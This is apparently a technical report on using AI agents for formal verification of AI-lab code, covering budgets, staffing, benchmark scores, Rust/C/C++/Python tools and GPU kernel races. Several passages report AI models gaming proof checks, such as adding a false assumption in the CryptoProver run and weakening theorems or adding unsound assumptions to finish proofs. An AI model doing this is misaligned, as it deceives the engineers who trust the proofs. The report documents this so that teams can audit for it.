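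A project that counted a person's time gives a better guide to the total saving. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Lean to verify the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share data. Lean's developers report that this took 27 working days with Claude and would have taken an estimated five to six months without it. That is a four- to fivefold saving, far below the factor of 500 that the press figures for Signal suggest. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight, and one of them took two days. Although the comparison relies on an estimate and a single project, a lead who has to pay for both the engineers and the model should plan on a saving closer to a factor of four than 500.

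### A worked budget

Suppose a lab wants to verify a 2,000-line cache manager written in Rust. The proof should show that no freed block stays in a table and that requests share blocks only when the rules allow it. A proof engineer or developer costs $4,000 a week, or $200,000 over 50 weeks. The numbers of weeks below are assumptions that a team should replace with its own.

| Item | Time | Cost |
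|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing the specification | 6 weeks | $24,000 |
| Modeling libraries and code that the tool can't handle | 4 weeks | $16,000 |
| Supervising the agents and auditing their work | 3 weeks | $12,000 |
| Review by a second proof engineer | 2 weeks | $8,000 |
| Time of the developers who own the code | 4 weeks | $16,000 |
| Model use: 200 million output tokens | | $10,000 |
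| **Total** | **19 weeks** | **$86,000** |

The token price, $50 per million output tokens, is for Claude Fable 5.1 in autumn 2026 and comes from The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The $10,000 would pay for three failures as expensive as Fiducia's and one success at about twice the price of the curve25519-dalek run. The $10,000 leaves out the charge for input tokens, which can add up when an agent rereads the same files many times.

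The total is $43 a line. At the $160 a line that Klein forecast for a second kernel, the same component would cost $320,000 by hand, nearly four times as much. That ratio matches Sergey's experience, though it depends mainly on the number of weeks assumed.

The total depends more on staff time than on the price of tokens. If the token price halves, the lab saves $5,000, or 6 percent. If the specification takes twice as long, the lab pays another $24,000, or 28 percent. At a lab where an engineer costs $500,000 a year, the total rises to $200,000, and tokens account for only 5 percent of it. The lab may also lose more than the developers' salaries for their four weeks, because they aren't working on the next model during that time.

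For very large proofs, tokens can be the largest cost. The same article from The Next Web reports that Anthropic used about six billion output tokens to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That would cost $300,000 at the price above, although the company used an internal model and was not billed. A lead who receives an estimate in tokens should also ask whether it covers one proof or the whole project. A hundred million output tokens cost $5,000, but if each of 239 entry points needed that many, the total would be almost $1.2 million.

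Whether $86,000 is worth spending depends on the bugs it would prevent. If a serious fault in the cache manager would cost the lab $1 million, the proof pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that fault by 8.6 percentage points more than the same money spent on testing would. A proof written by hand would have to lower it by 32 points, and few components that already work are that risky. If the fault would cost $10 million, because it shows one customer's data to another, the thresholds fall to 0.9 and 3.2 points. Kleppmann points out that software developers often ignore such losses because their users bear them. A lab that runs its own serving code, however, bears more of them itself.

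Verified code still needs a testing budget. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, said his firm had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Wilson sells testing, but his account is consistent with the Lean compression library, which had bugs in parts the proof didn't cover.

### Kleppmann's prediction, a year later

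In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification much cheaper and bring it into mainstream software engineering. He expected the limiting factor to soon be culture rather than technology.

He was right that proofs would become cheaper. When he wrote, a specialist still had to guide the model through a proof, but within a year agents were writing proofs about whole libraries largely on their own. He was also right that the difficulty would move to the specification, which is the largest item in the budget above. Metz still described the same obstacle in November 2026.

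A model can get past a proof checker without an invalid proof by adding a false assumption, as in the early CryptoProver run. Kleppmann was therefore too optimistic when he wrote that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. A team can detect new assumptions automatically, but it has to build and maintain the tools to do so.

Formal verification has not become mainstream. The published successes come mostly from AI companies, Microsoft and university researchers, and many concern cryptography. Some of that work began before the prediction. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would verify the new Rust code in SymCrypt. Inc. Russia reports that large technology companies remain cautious because of the cost and time involved.

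Investors are betting that this will change. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that Axiom, a company with about 20 employees, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Inc. Russia reports that &Truth, where Sergey is now chief scientist and which Sun joined in August, has raised $70 million, and that Harmonic has raised $295 million. These sums reflect investors' expectations and are weak evidence of how many engineers use the tools. Chip companies provide more direct evidence of change. Harmonic's agent Aristotle now handles Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and Nvidia is among the chipmakers testing it.

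## Finding and training the people

The budget above assumed that a lab could find a proof engineer for $4,000 a week. For AI infrastructure, finding one may be hard at any price, because the work takes four skills that people usually learn in different places: writing the specification, finding the invariants, using the proof tool and understanding the system being verified. AI models have made it much easier to manage without an expert in the tool, but they have helped less with the other three skills.

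### Four skills in one small proof

The cache manager from the budget needs all four. Requests can share blocks, so suppose each block has a counter of how many requests hold it. When a request finishes, the code lowers the counters of its blocks and adds any block whose counter reaches zero to a list of free blocks. The lab wants a proof that no block on the free list is still in a request's table.

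This property is too weak to serve as an invariant on its own. Suppose two requests hold block 15 but its counter is 1. The property still holds, since block 15 isn't free. When one of the requests finishes, the counter drops to 0 and the block goes on the free list, although the other request still holds it. The real program never reaches that first state, but the property doesn't rule it out. The engineer has to find another invariant, that each block's counter equals the number of requests holding that block, and prove the two together.

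Knowing the system matters as much as knowing how to write proofs. A serving program may keep the contents of a free memory block in case the next request begins with the same text. A proof specialist who doesn't know this might specify that no request can read data left by an earlier one, which would forbid a useful optimization. An engineer on the serving team would know about the reuse but might never think of the counter invariant. Whoever thinks of it must still express it in Verus or Lean, where counting over a changing set of tables takes several lemmas.

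Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 account by a verification expert, divides work in Lean into five tasks: working out the concepts, translating them into Lean, splitting theorems into lemmas, proving the lemmas, and finding out why Lean rejected something. The author's worst problems tended to come from an early choice of data type that made a later theorem false, which meant rewriting several definitions and proofs. They rarely came from proving a single theorem.

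GPU kernels and distributed training require further knowledge, such as the order in which threads see each other's writes, or what happens when one machine in a thousand fails during a run. Engineers mostly learn this on the job at the few companies that run large clusters, while proof specialists mostly come from universities. According to Galois, as late as 2024 someone who wanted to formalize a paper in Lean could go to graduate school, hope that an expert took an interest, or give up. People who can both program and write proofs are rare even without GPU expertise. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) attributes the small size of verification benchmarks to this shortage, since writing one task takes expertise in programming, specification and theorem proving.

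### The size of the pool

There seems to be no census of proof engineers, and existing surveys are more useful for opinions than for headcounts. The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods collected answers from more than 130 people, mostly researchers with ties to one conference. Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, put some of the same questions to seven engineers at companies such as ASML and Philips, all of whom use Dezyne, a modeling language with a built-in model checker. Five of the seven thought it possible to judge the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42 percent of the experts in the 2020 survey. Seven people are too small a sample to prove much, but those who develop a method may well think it more necessary than those who use it to ship products.

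Dezyne should be easier to learn than most formal tools because its language looks like ordinary programming and it generates the C or C++ code itself. The engineers still found complex algorithms hard to express in it, and one told the interviewers that the main problem was knowing whether you are modeling the right thing. The study probably understates the difficulty. The tool's maker proposed the participants, and one of the five authors works there. The researchers also kept only people with at least six months' experience, which excluded anyone who gave up before then.

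Proof assistants are even harder. In the Galois account, someone who reasons about programs for a living describes learning Lean in 2025 and finding it more frustrating than any other kind of tool.

Chiari and colleagues want universities to offer degrees for formal methods (FM) engineers, which wouldn't help a lab hiring this year. They also point out that the chip-design industry adopted formal methods decades ago. A lab that designs its own chips may therefore already employ people who know model checking and equivalence checking, though their experience is with circuits, not serving code.

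Startups compete for the same people. &Truth has already hired Sergey of the Move project and Sun of CryptoProver, and Axiom's $200 million is enough to pay each of its roughly 20 employees $500,000 a year for 20 years. A lab can also hire a startup instead of competing with it for staff.

### How NVIDIA trained its firmware engineers

NVIDIA taught formal proof to people who already knew its hardware. They used SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language with its own automated verifier. The fullest account is AdaCore's case study *NVIDIA*. AdaCore sells the SPARK tools, so the study was unlikely to dwell on failures.

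NVIDIA's security team proposed that the company stop using C, an idea one vice president called "fairly heretical". As a trial, a small team spent the last quarter of 2018 converting nearly all of two C programs to SPARK. Other security processors depend on one of the programs when they start, and the other resizes protected regions of memory. Five developers had SPARK training at the end of the trial. By the second quarter of 2022 more than 50 did, including 20 in a single manager's group. That is about 13 new people a year, and about 0.2 percent of a company with 25,000 employees. NVIDIA first sent people to AdaCore's courses and later wrote its own.

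Managers questioned whether they could find enough engineers for SPARK, a little-known language, and whether it would catch errors of logic. They also asked who would help when a team got stuck. James Xu, who manages GPU software security, expected development to take twice as long as in C. The delay turned out to be "a minor annoyance", as long as teams used SPARK on small, isolated pieces of code. An outside safety assessor preferred SPARK to C for safety-critical work, provided the developers had enough training. Customers' auditors also had less to read because SPARK ruled out whole classes of error.

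Cameron Buschardt, who designs an embedded operating system, had the hardest time. He needed to prove that critical code matched a model of it, and he called his first attempts at non-trivial algorithms "disastrous". After he had learned the method, he was shocked at how much his team could prove. He also found that new SPARK modules and equivalent C modules produced almost identical machine code.

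His experience differs from that of most of the fifty. The usual goal at NVIDIA is to show that a program has no run-time errors, such as an overflow or an access outside an array. The language supplies that specification, and the solver finds much of the proof. This is probably a large part of why so many firmware engineers could learn to do it. AdaCore's account is good evidence that a chip company can train its staff to this level, but much weaker evidence that it can train them to prove that code computes the right result.

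NVIDIA's own publications support the outline of this account, but the headcounts come from AdaCore. NVIDIA's *Maximum Security Vision* confirms that the company writes some firmware in Ada and SPARK. Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale*, another AdaCore publication, reports that NVIDIA's Marko Mitic was still arguing for SPARK over testing alone at the DEF CON security conference in 2025, nearly seven years after the trial. Mitic used to lead NVIDIA's response to security incidents, and InfoconDB's *Marko Mitic* gives that experience as his reason for promoting SPARK.

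An AI lab could copy this program for firmware, but not for most of its other code. NVIDIA and AdaCore have published a reference process for developing car software in SPARK, and it leaves out concurrency. GPU kernels and training runs are highly concurrent.

### What the benchmarks measure

If AI models can write proofs, a lab may not need many people who can. The benchmarks for this have improved quickly. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues) contains 189 small programming tasks in Lean. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 500 theorems from 23 real Lean projects, and each proof depends on an average of 68 other definitions and lemmas. The vericoding benchmark has more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) retested 423 of those in Lean.

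| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Verina, 189 tasks | OpenAI o3: 4.9% of proofs | Aleph, May 2026: 100% |
| VeriSoftBench, 100-task subset | Gemini 3 Pro: 65% | Claude Opus 5, October 2026: 99–100% |
| Vericoding, 423 Lean tasks | GPT-5: 22.5% | GPT-5.4, May 2026: 95% |

Logical Intelligence (2026), the company that makes the Aleph agent, reports that the Verina team confirmed the agent's score. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports the October figures, which are for Claude Code without any special proof tools. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 to 97 of the same hundred tasks, and one of its runs cost $69. Lwin didn't test the other 400 tasks. In the benchmark's original evaluation, the best model proved 41 percent of the full set with hand-picked context and 35 percent with the raw project files.

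Much of the gain came from how people ran the models. Yao found that GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent of the vericoding tasks with reasoning off and five attempts per task. With reasoning on, a search tool for Lean's mathematical library and ten calls, the same model solved 60.3 percent. With fifty calls, it solved 95 percent. The model could read Lean's errors and try again, as human beginners do for months.

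Agents can also write proofs cheaply. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, a report from October 2026, describes agents that proved every theorem in a benchmark of Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The team behind it verifies code for customers and doesn't yet know how far the result carries over to that work, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

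All of these proof scores are limited to measuring skill with the tool, because the benchmark supplies the statement and the model only has to prove it. The one early result on writing specifications is from Verina, where o3 got 52.3 percent right, and at that time writing them looked easier than writing proofs.

Finding invariants is harder to test, but *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-module projects. The best agent finished 27. Every agent failed on ten of the projects, whether or not it received working code to start from. The failures were concentrated in invariants that span several modules, protocol consistency, and projects with their own mathematical theories. Agents tended to work on each specification separately when they needed a shared library of lemmas. The counter invariant above is a small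 case of the same problem, because reading any single function in the cache manager would not reveal it.

Those results are from August 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Lwin used GPT-6 Astra to complete a Lean proof of 28,600 lines in 233 files, but an operator gave the model strategic guidance, so the proof doesn't show that the model could have organized the work alone.

### What supervisors still do

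The Galois expert spent part of 2025 directing Claude Code as it formalized a 2009 paper on concurrent programs. Claude wrote nearly all of the 2,535 lines of Lean, about half of them proofs, and got roughly halfway through the plan. It usually needed a few rounds of correction, and it sometimes repeatedly tried the same failed approach.

The errors that took the most work to fix were rare. Claude would get a concept wrong in a way that Lean accepted, repeat the error in comments, and later rely on those comments. Fixing this took experience with proofs, and Galois estimates that the project took longer than it would have by hand. The author also trusted the theorems more than the definitions, because Lean can't check whether a definition captures the intended idea.

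The complaint about speed is now mostly out of date. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a supervisor directed GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 as they wrote verified SPARK software, including a prototype of SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines. The supervisor wrote no code or proofs, but chose among the agents' suggestions and decided when a problem needed a stronger prover. The agents completed every module they attempted, and the only attempt the supervisor abandoned was on an open problem.

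The complaint about deep errors is still valid. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents tend to weaken a theorem or add an unsound assumption when that lets them complete the proof, and that people had to step in more often as proofs got harder. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), Claude cut the unproved assumptions in the verification of a linked list from 75 to 11, but the user had to point out things it had omitted.

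Some errors in a proof predate the AI agent working on it. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped finish a proof about a garbage collector, the part of a language's runtime that reclaims unused memory. An earlier proof had assumed, roughly, that old objects never point to newer ones. That assumption is reasonable if programs never change an object after creating it, but it became false when the team extended the collector to handle such changes. Understanding why depends more on knowing garbage collectors than on knowing Rocq, the proof assistant.

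Most of these supervisors were skilled with proof tools before they started using agents. *Assuming You Knew* (2026) was written by an experienced Rocq user, who was impressed by the routine proofs that Claude Code wrote and sketched a proof by hand when a definition in the paper turned out to be wrong. Sergey is a professor of computer science. Anthropic, which has better access to Claude than anyone, still worked with a verification company. The evidence therefore shows what experts can do with agents, and we can infer little from it about whether a GPU engineer with two weeks of training would catch the same mistakes.

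In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean. The company says this took about two days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand, a reduction of more than 300-fold. This result calls for similar caution, because the textbook already specified what every statement should be.

### Staffing a project

Skill with the proof tool is no longer a good reason to hire someone. Labs can buy access to AI agents that have most of this skill, including the knowledge of syntax and libraries that used to take beginners months to learn. These agents can also find many local invariants, but they are less reliable when an invariant spans a whole system. The scarce skills are still deciding what to prove, spotting bad assumptions, and knowing how the hardware or the training run behaves.

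For most labs, the sensible team is one or two experienced proof engineers working with the developers who own the code. The developers don't need to write proofs, but they should learn to read a specification and challenge it, which takes much less teaching than Lean. *ProofStudio* (2026), which runs five proof assistants in a web browser for learners, argues that engineers still need to read formal statements and inspect their assumptions.

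In the budget for the cache manager, the component would take about 80 weeks of expert work by hand. With agents, the specification, supervision and review would take 11 weeks, or 15 if a specialist also has to model the libraries. On those assumed figures, each proof engineer could cover five to seven times as many components. The lab would still need at least two proof engineers, because the budget includes a second one to review the first one's work.

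## Choosing tools for systems code in C, C++, Rust and Python

Once a team is in place, its lead needs a tool that can handle the code. The choice is much narrower than the full list of tools, because each one supports only part of the language it targets, and a program that serves models may mix Python, C++, Rust and C.

### From source code to statements

Code reaches a proof in three steps. A front end translates the source into logic, a generator produces the statements that must be true for the code to meet its specification, and a solver or a person proves them. In Rust, the slot function from the introduction is one line:

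```
table[pos / b] * b + pos % b
```

Aeneas, a front end that translates Rust into Lean, turns this into a function with three possible outcomes: a normal result, a panic (Rust's controlled crash) or running forever. Each operation that could panic becomes a separate step. The team then has to prove roughly the following, where MAX is the largest integer the type can hold:

```
b is not 0                               (division, remainder)
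pos / b  <  length of table              (lookup)
table[pos / b] * b  <=  MAX              (multiplication)
table[pos / b] * b + pos % b  <=  MAX    (addition)
result  <=  N*b - 1                      (specification)
```

The statements about division and lookup follow from the specification's assumptions, but the one about multiplication doesn't, because nothing limits the size of the pool. The proof with unlimited integers didn't reveal this overflow, but here the team can't overlook it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* points out that proofs about translated Rust can need such bounds even when they don't affect the mathematical answer.

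A verification tool's front end has to give a meaning to every construct the code uses, and its designers must decide at which stage of compilation to take the code from the compiler. According to *Corten* (Farka, Abate and colleagues, 2026), most Rust verifiers start from MIR, an intermediate form that records which parts of the program may use each piece of memory but has lost the structure of the source, so engineers have to prove statements that no longer look like the code. The paper's tool, also called Corten, starts from an earlier form and displays something close to the original Rust. So far it has been used to prove the memory safety of an allocator of about 300 lines.

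### Why proof assistants were slow at this

Leonardo de Moura, who created the SMT solver Z3, started Lean partly because proofs that relied on such solvers were too brittle for whole programs. A minor edit to the code could break a proof that had worked. But in their June 2026 talk, Lean's developers acknowledged that generating the statements to be proved inside a proof assistant had not scaled in Rocq or Lean.

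Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a tiny program. It reads a number into b, copies it to a, and then runs n rounds, each of which doubles a and subtracts b from it. Since v + v − v = v, a person can see that a ends up equal to the input for any n. In Lean's standard framework, the time to prove this grew faster than n.

Part of the difficulty is that expressions can grow exponentially. If a tool writes out the value of a in full without simplifying it, the expression contains the input 3 times after one round, 2,047 times after ten and over two million times after twenty. Storing each repeated expression once avoids this growth. A new framework called SymM does this, applies proof rules more efficiently and reuses work from one statement to the next. With SymM, the time grew in proportion to n, up to n = 1,000.

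The developers also tried SymM on Velvet, a verifier built in Lean that resembles Dafny. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny. With SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. The results are preliminary and come from small programs, but they suggest that slowness will soon be a weak reason to avoid proof assistants.

### Rust

Rust has the best selection of tools, partly because its compiler already does some of the verification. In ordinary ("safe") code, the compiler guarantees that while one part of a program can change a piece of memory, no other part can use it. Aeneas relies on this guarantee to treat functions as pure mathematics and ignore pointers. The guarantee doesn't cover blocks marked `unsafe`, where a programmer may follow raw pointers, and Aeneas doesn't accept such blocks.

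*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of tools on unsafe Rust, a campaign to verify the language's standard library. The main tool was Kani, a model checker that runs a function on symbolic inputs that stand for every possible value. The team could automatically generate Kani checks for 16,748 of the library's 33,955 functions, and 11,970 functions passed, or 35 percent of the library. Most of these checks rule out only certain memory errors and overflows. Only 989 functions, including ones that people checked by hand, have been proved to meet a written contract.

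The gaps are more useful to a lead than the total. Of the functions that the generator skipped, 56 percent were generic, meaning that the caller chooses the types later, so the generator couldn't produce inputs for them. Many failures came from missing models of functions outside Rust, mostly instructions that process several numbers at once, which AI code uses heavily. For linked lists the campaign used another tool, VeriFast, which needs detailed annotations but can handle chains of pointers of any length. The campaign found no new memory-safety vulnerability, so the library's existing tests had evidently worked well.

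Translating Rust into a proof assistant brings different problems, which Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe unusually frankly in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They worked on Plonky3, a library for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and used both Aeneas and a similar front end called Hax.

The team ran into compatibility problems before it began any proofs. Aeneas, Hax and the mathematical libraries each required a different version of Lean, so the team couldn't combine them in one project until the maintainers coordinated their releases. Even then, the Hax work used Lean 4.26.0 and the Aeneas work used 4.28.0. Aeneas also contained a lemma with the same name as one in Lean's standard libraries, so a file couldn't import both until the team fixed the conflict itself.

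The front ends then failed on parts of the code. Aeneas couldn't translate generic functions or follow calls into outside libraries, including Rust's standard functions for reading and writing data. To work around this, the team rewrote the mathematical core of Plonky3's `fold_matrix` as a new function, `fold_step`, which uses only 64-bit integers. They proved that `fold_step` computes the right formula and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. The proof assumes that p, the prime number at which the arithmetic wraps around, satisfies p² ≤ 2⁶⁴−1, so p must be below 2³². The theorem covers only `fold_step`, so someone still has to make sure that `fold_matrix` does the same thing, and check again whenever either function changes.

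Missing lemmas took up more time, because no existing lemma connected the translated code to the mathematical definition of folding and people had to build the link from smaller ones. The AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about a scheduling function in February 2026, but the team had to find loop invariants by hand. Newer models would probably find more of these invariants, but a better prover wouldn't help with code that the front end can't translate.

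Microsoft's SymCrypt team seems to have had an easier time with Aeneas. Lean's developers report that the team verifies Rust as its software engineers wrote it, without restricting them to a special subset. One likely reason is that Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, co-created Aeneas, so the team could improve the front end when it failed. A lab without an Aeneas developer should plan for an experience closer to the one with Plonky3.

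The problem with input and output is fairly simple to solve. In a checkpoint loader, for example, developers can separate the code that interprets bytes from the code that reads the disk, then prove that interpreting a saved checkpoint restores the original values and test the disk access in the usual way. *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a post by Runtime Verification, the company that did the Plonky3 work, recommends much the same division. The company's typical first project takes two engineers four to eight weeks and covers a single function or small module.

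Unsafe code is harder to set aside. Google's zerocopy team is building Anneal, which lets developers write Lean specifications in the comments of unsafe Rust and describe opaque operations as axioms. These axioms need the same careful audit as those in the CryptoProver run. Unverified code also remains dangerous in a library known for being verified. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found thirteen vulnerabilities in two such Rust libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One was a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in Signal.

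For the cache manager in the budget, the main choice is between Kani and Verus. *Kani* (2026) reports that Verus projects needed about 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of code, while Kani covered a 9,500-line library with 125 contract annotations and 153 harnesses, the short programs that set up each check. But Kani normally explores loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, and it suits properties such as "this never reads outside the array". Verus is better suited to proving that every counter matches the number of requests holding its block, for any number of requests.

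### C and Apple's corecrypto

C is a smaller language than C++, and researchers have defined it formally in proof assistants. Pointers make C code harder to verify because two of them may refer to the same memory. A write through one then changes what the other reads, and the compiler doesn't rule this out. Verifiable C, a tool for Rocq, handles this with separation logic, in which a specification states which memory a function owns and which regions don't overlap. *QCP* (2025) describes a newer tool that turns annotated C into separation-logic statements and lets the user prove them in Rocq.

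Verifiable C takes its definition of C from the CompCert compiler. *Formal Verification of the Safegcd Implementation* (2025), which applies Verifiable C to a cryptographic library, warns that this definition may not match the official standard and has contained small errors. CompCert is now available to Lean users. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents helped port it in six weeks, which suggests that AI may also reduce the cost of building missing tools.

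Apple's corecrypto library shows how much a team may have to build even for C. The library handles encryption on more than 2.5 billion devices, and Apple wanted proofs for two of its quantum-resistant algorithms, ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA. Apple already had over 15 years of experience with formal verification in chip design. It wrote the code in portable C and rewrote the most performance-critical parts by hand in ARM64 assembly.

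Most existing tools didn't fit. Some didn't support ARM64. Others could verify the C or the assembly but not the two working together, and some would have forced Apple to maintain new developer tools everywhere it uses corecrypto. The company therefore connected tools it already knew, in several stages:

1. Engineers translated the C by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing algorithms. Galois' Software Analysis Workbench (SAW) then proved that the Cryptol and the C agree.
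2. SAW can't handle the advanced mathematics in the official standards, so Galois built a translator, to Apple's specification, from Cryptol to the proof assistant Isabelle.
3. Engineers wrote the standards in Isabelle by hand and proved that the translated code matches them, in more than 50,000 proof steps.
4. They proved each ARM64 routine equivalent to the C routine it replaces, which is easier than comparing assembly with a mathematical standard.

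A mistake in the handwritten Cryptol would make SAW's proof fail. No tool can check the handwritten Isabelle version of the standard this way, so people have to compare it with the published text.

The work uncovered a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. In rare cases, numbers could fall outside the range that the next routine could handle, and the output would be wrong. Apple believes that conventional testing would not have caught the error. Apple doesn't give the numbers, but a similar invented case in ML-KEM shows why that is plausible. ML-KEM coefficients lie between 0 and 3,328, and a signed 16-bit integer holds at most 32,767. Code can safely add nine coefficients before reducing the sum, since 9 × 3,328 is 29,952, but a sum of ten can reach 33,280 and overflow. If the ten coefficients are random, the chance of an overflow is less than one in 100 trillion.

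Apple's proofs assume that the C compiler is correct. SAW also couldn't cover every message length in ML-DSA, so Apple proved the routine that processes each block and tested the rest. Apple's experience suggests that an AI lab could verify small C routines that implement a published standard, but may not find a tool that works without modification.

### C++ and Python

C++ is much harder to translate because so much can happen in a short expression. In C++, `table[i] * b` may call two user-defined functions. Either may throw an exception, and the program must then clean up every local object in the right order. Templates add code that exists only after the compiler has filled in the types. Verification tools therefore tend to work from a real compiler's output. BRiCk, a Rocq framework for C++, uses the Clang compiler to read the program. ESBMC, a model checker, accepts C++ but explores loops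 only up to a limit by default. A lab would probably do better to move a critical routine into plain C or Rust than to verify it inside a large C++ library. GPU kernels often use a dialect of C++ and need their own tools.

In Python, the meaning of a line can depend on values that exist only when it runs. The slot formula becomes `table[pos // B] * B + pos % B`. The result can overflow if `table` is a 32-bit NumPy array, but not if it is an ordinary list, because Python's integers have no maximum. A position of −1 doesn't cause an error. With B at 64, −1 // 64 is −1, which selects the last entry of the table, so the function may return a valid slot in the wrong block.

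Python verifiers support only a restricted form of the language. Nagini, for example, proves properties of programs that declare their types and keep to them. CrossHair uses an SMT solver to look for inputs that violate a function's contract, which can find bugs but usually doesn't prove their absence. Neither tool can check much of what happens in a call to PyTorch or NumPy, because most of that work runs in C and C++. It is more practical to keep Python as an unverified outer layer and put the critical logic in a small Rust module.

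### Concurrent code

Concurrency causes bugs in every language. Suppose two requests share a cache block, so its counter is 2, and they finish at the same moment on different threads. Both threads read 2, subtract 1 and write 1. The counter never reaches 0, so the block never returns to the pool. Safe Rust stops threads from writing to the same ordinary memory at the same time, but a programmer can still create this bug by reading and writing an atomic counter in separate steps. A proof has to cover every order of events, and two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

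Neither Aeneas nor Kani supports concurrent code. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust* (2025) notes that the engine behind Kani was designed for concurrency, so the missing part is probably the front end. Verus and VeriFast handle threads. Yet two of the 29 challenges in the standard library campaign concern concurrent types, and Cook and colleagues report that neither challenge had an accepted solution. Those types let processors reorder some reads and writes, so one thread may see another's changes in an unexpected order. The proof therefore needs a formal model of what the hardware allows.

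The team can avoid much of this by designing the cache manager so that a single thread owns the block tables and the other threads send it messages. They can then verify that thread as sequential code and check the messages with a model checker.

### Verifying the compiled program

A team can also prove properties of the compiled machine code instead of the source code. The front end only has to model the processor's instructions, so it can handle C++ and unsafe Rust. The proof also covers the compiler's output, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it. Anthropic took this approach in its fuzz-test project, and Google DeepMind did so with an ARM build of Signal's library. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepMind chose the binary to make the method reusable for other software. The approach doesn't help much with Python, because the machine code is the interpreter's and the program is only its input.

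Compilation removes types and variable names, so the proof is about registers and addresses. The proof also depends on the processor. If a C version of the slot function divides by zero, an x86 processor raises an exception, an ARM64 processor returns 0 and a RISC-V processor returns a number with every bit set. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies a 6,476-line C engine that generates machine code as it runs. This took 221,000 lines of Lean for RISC-V and another 264,000 for x86-64, or 34 and 41 lines per line of C. The figure for seL4 is 27, but this kind of engine is particularly difficult to verify.

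The proof is also tied to one build, because a new compiler version or optimization setting can change the machine instructions even when the source stays the same. The method is therefore most attractive for components that a lab runs on one kind of processor and rarely rebuilds, especially if AI agents write the proofs.

### Tools by language

| Language | Tools | What they handle | What they don't handle |
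|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | Aeneas, Hax | Safe functions with a mathematical specification | Unsafe code, outside libraries, many generic functions; Aeneas also excludes concurrency |
| Rust | Kani | Memory errors, panics and overflow, including in unsafe code | Concurrency, some pointer rules; loops of any length need extra annotations |
| Rust | Verus, VeriFast | Full specifications, unsafe code, threads | Code without detailed annotations; atomics with weak ordering remain difficult |
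| C | Verifiable C, QCP | Pointers and memory ownership | Automatic proof of difficult properties |
| C | SAW with Cryptol | Agreement between C and a model of the algorithm | Advanced mathematics, some inputs of variable length |
| C++ | BRiCk, ESBMC | Selected components; bounded checks | Large libraries with heavy use of templates |
| Python | Nagini, CrossHair | Typed code; searches for contract violations | Highly dynamic code, the inside of native libraries |
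| Any compiled language | Lean or Rocq with a processor model | The instructions that actually run | Other processors and builds; existing projects mostly cover sequential code |

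## Verifying GPU kernels

Most verification tools for C and C++ assume a single thread, exact arithmetic and documented hardware. A GPU kernel runs thousands of threads, rounds almost every result, and depends on hardware that its manufacturer only partly documents. Several tools from 2025 and 2026 handle some of these difficulties, and one has found faults in widely used AI libraries.

### Threads, barriers and copies

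On NVIDIA's GPUs, up to 1,024 threads form a block and exchange numbers through shared memory, a small, fast memory on the chip. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses softmax to illustrate the danger of reading this memory too early. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e^x for one number, divided by the sum of e^x over all of them. Suppose four threads each compute one exponential, store it in shared memory and then add up all four. If thread 0 reads thread 1's place in memory before thread 1 has stored its value, thread 0 adds whatever was there before.

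A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. The usual remedy is a barrier, a point that no thread can pass until every thread in the block has reached it. Tests often miss a forgotten barrier because the threads happen to run in a harmless order. One attention kernel in the FlashMLA library lacked a barrier and still passed all 1,534 of its test cases. In *SentryWard*, Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026) delayed some of the kernel's threads, and 637 of those cases gave wrong results.

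Recent chips complicate verification further because a thread can start a copy of the next matrix tile on a separate unit and keep running during the copy. The thread's progress therefore no longer shows that the data has arrived. Fast kernels have some warps fetch tiles while others multiply them. The warps coordinate through a barrier that counts the threads and bytes yet to arrive and opens when both counts reach zero.

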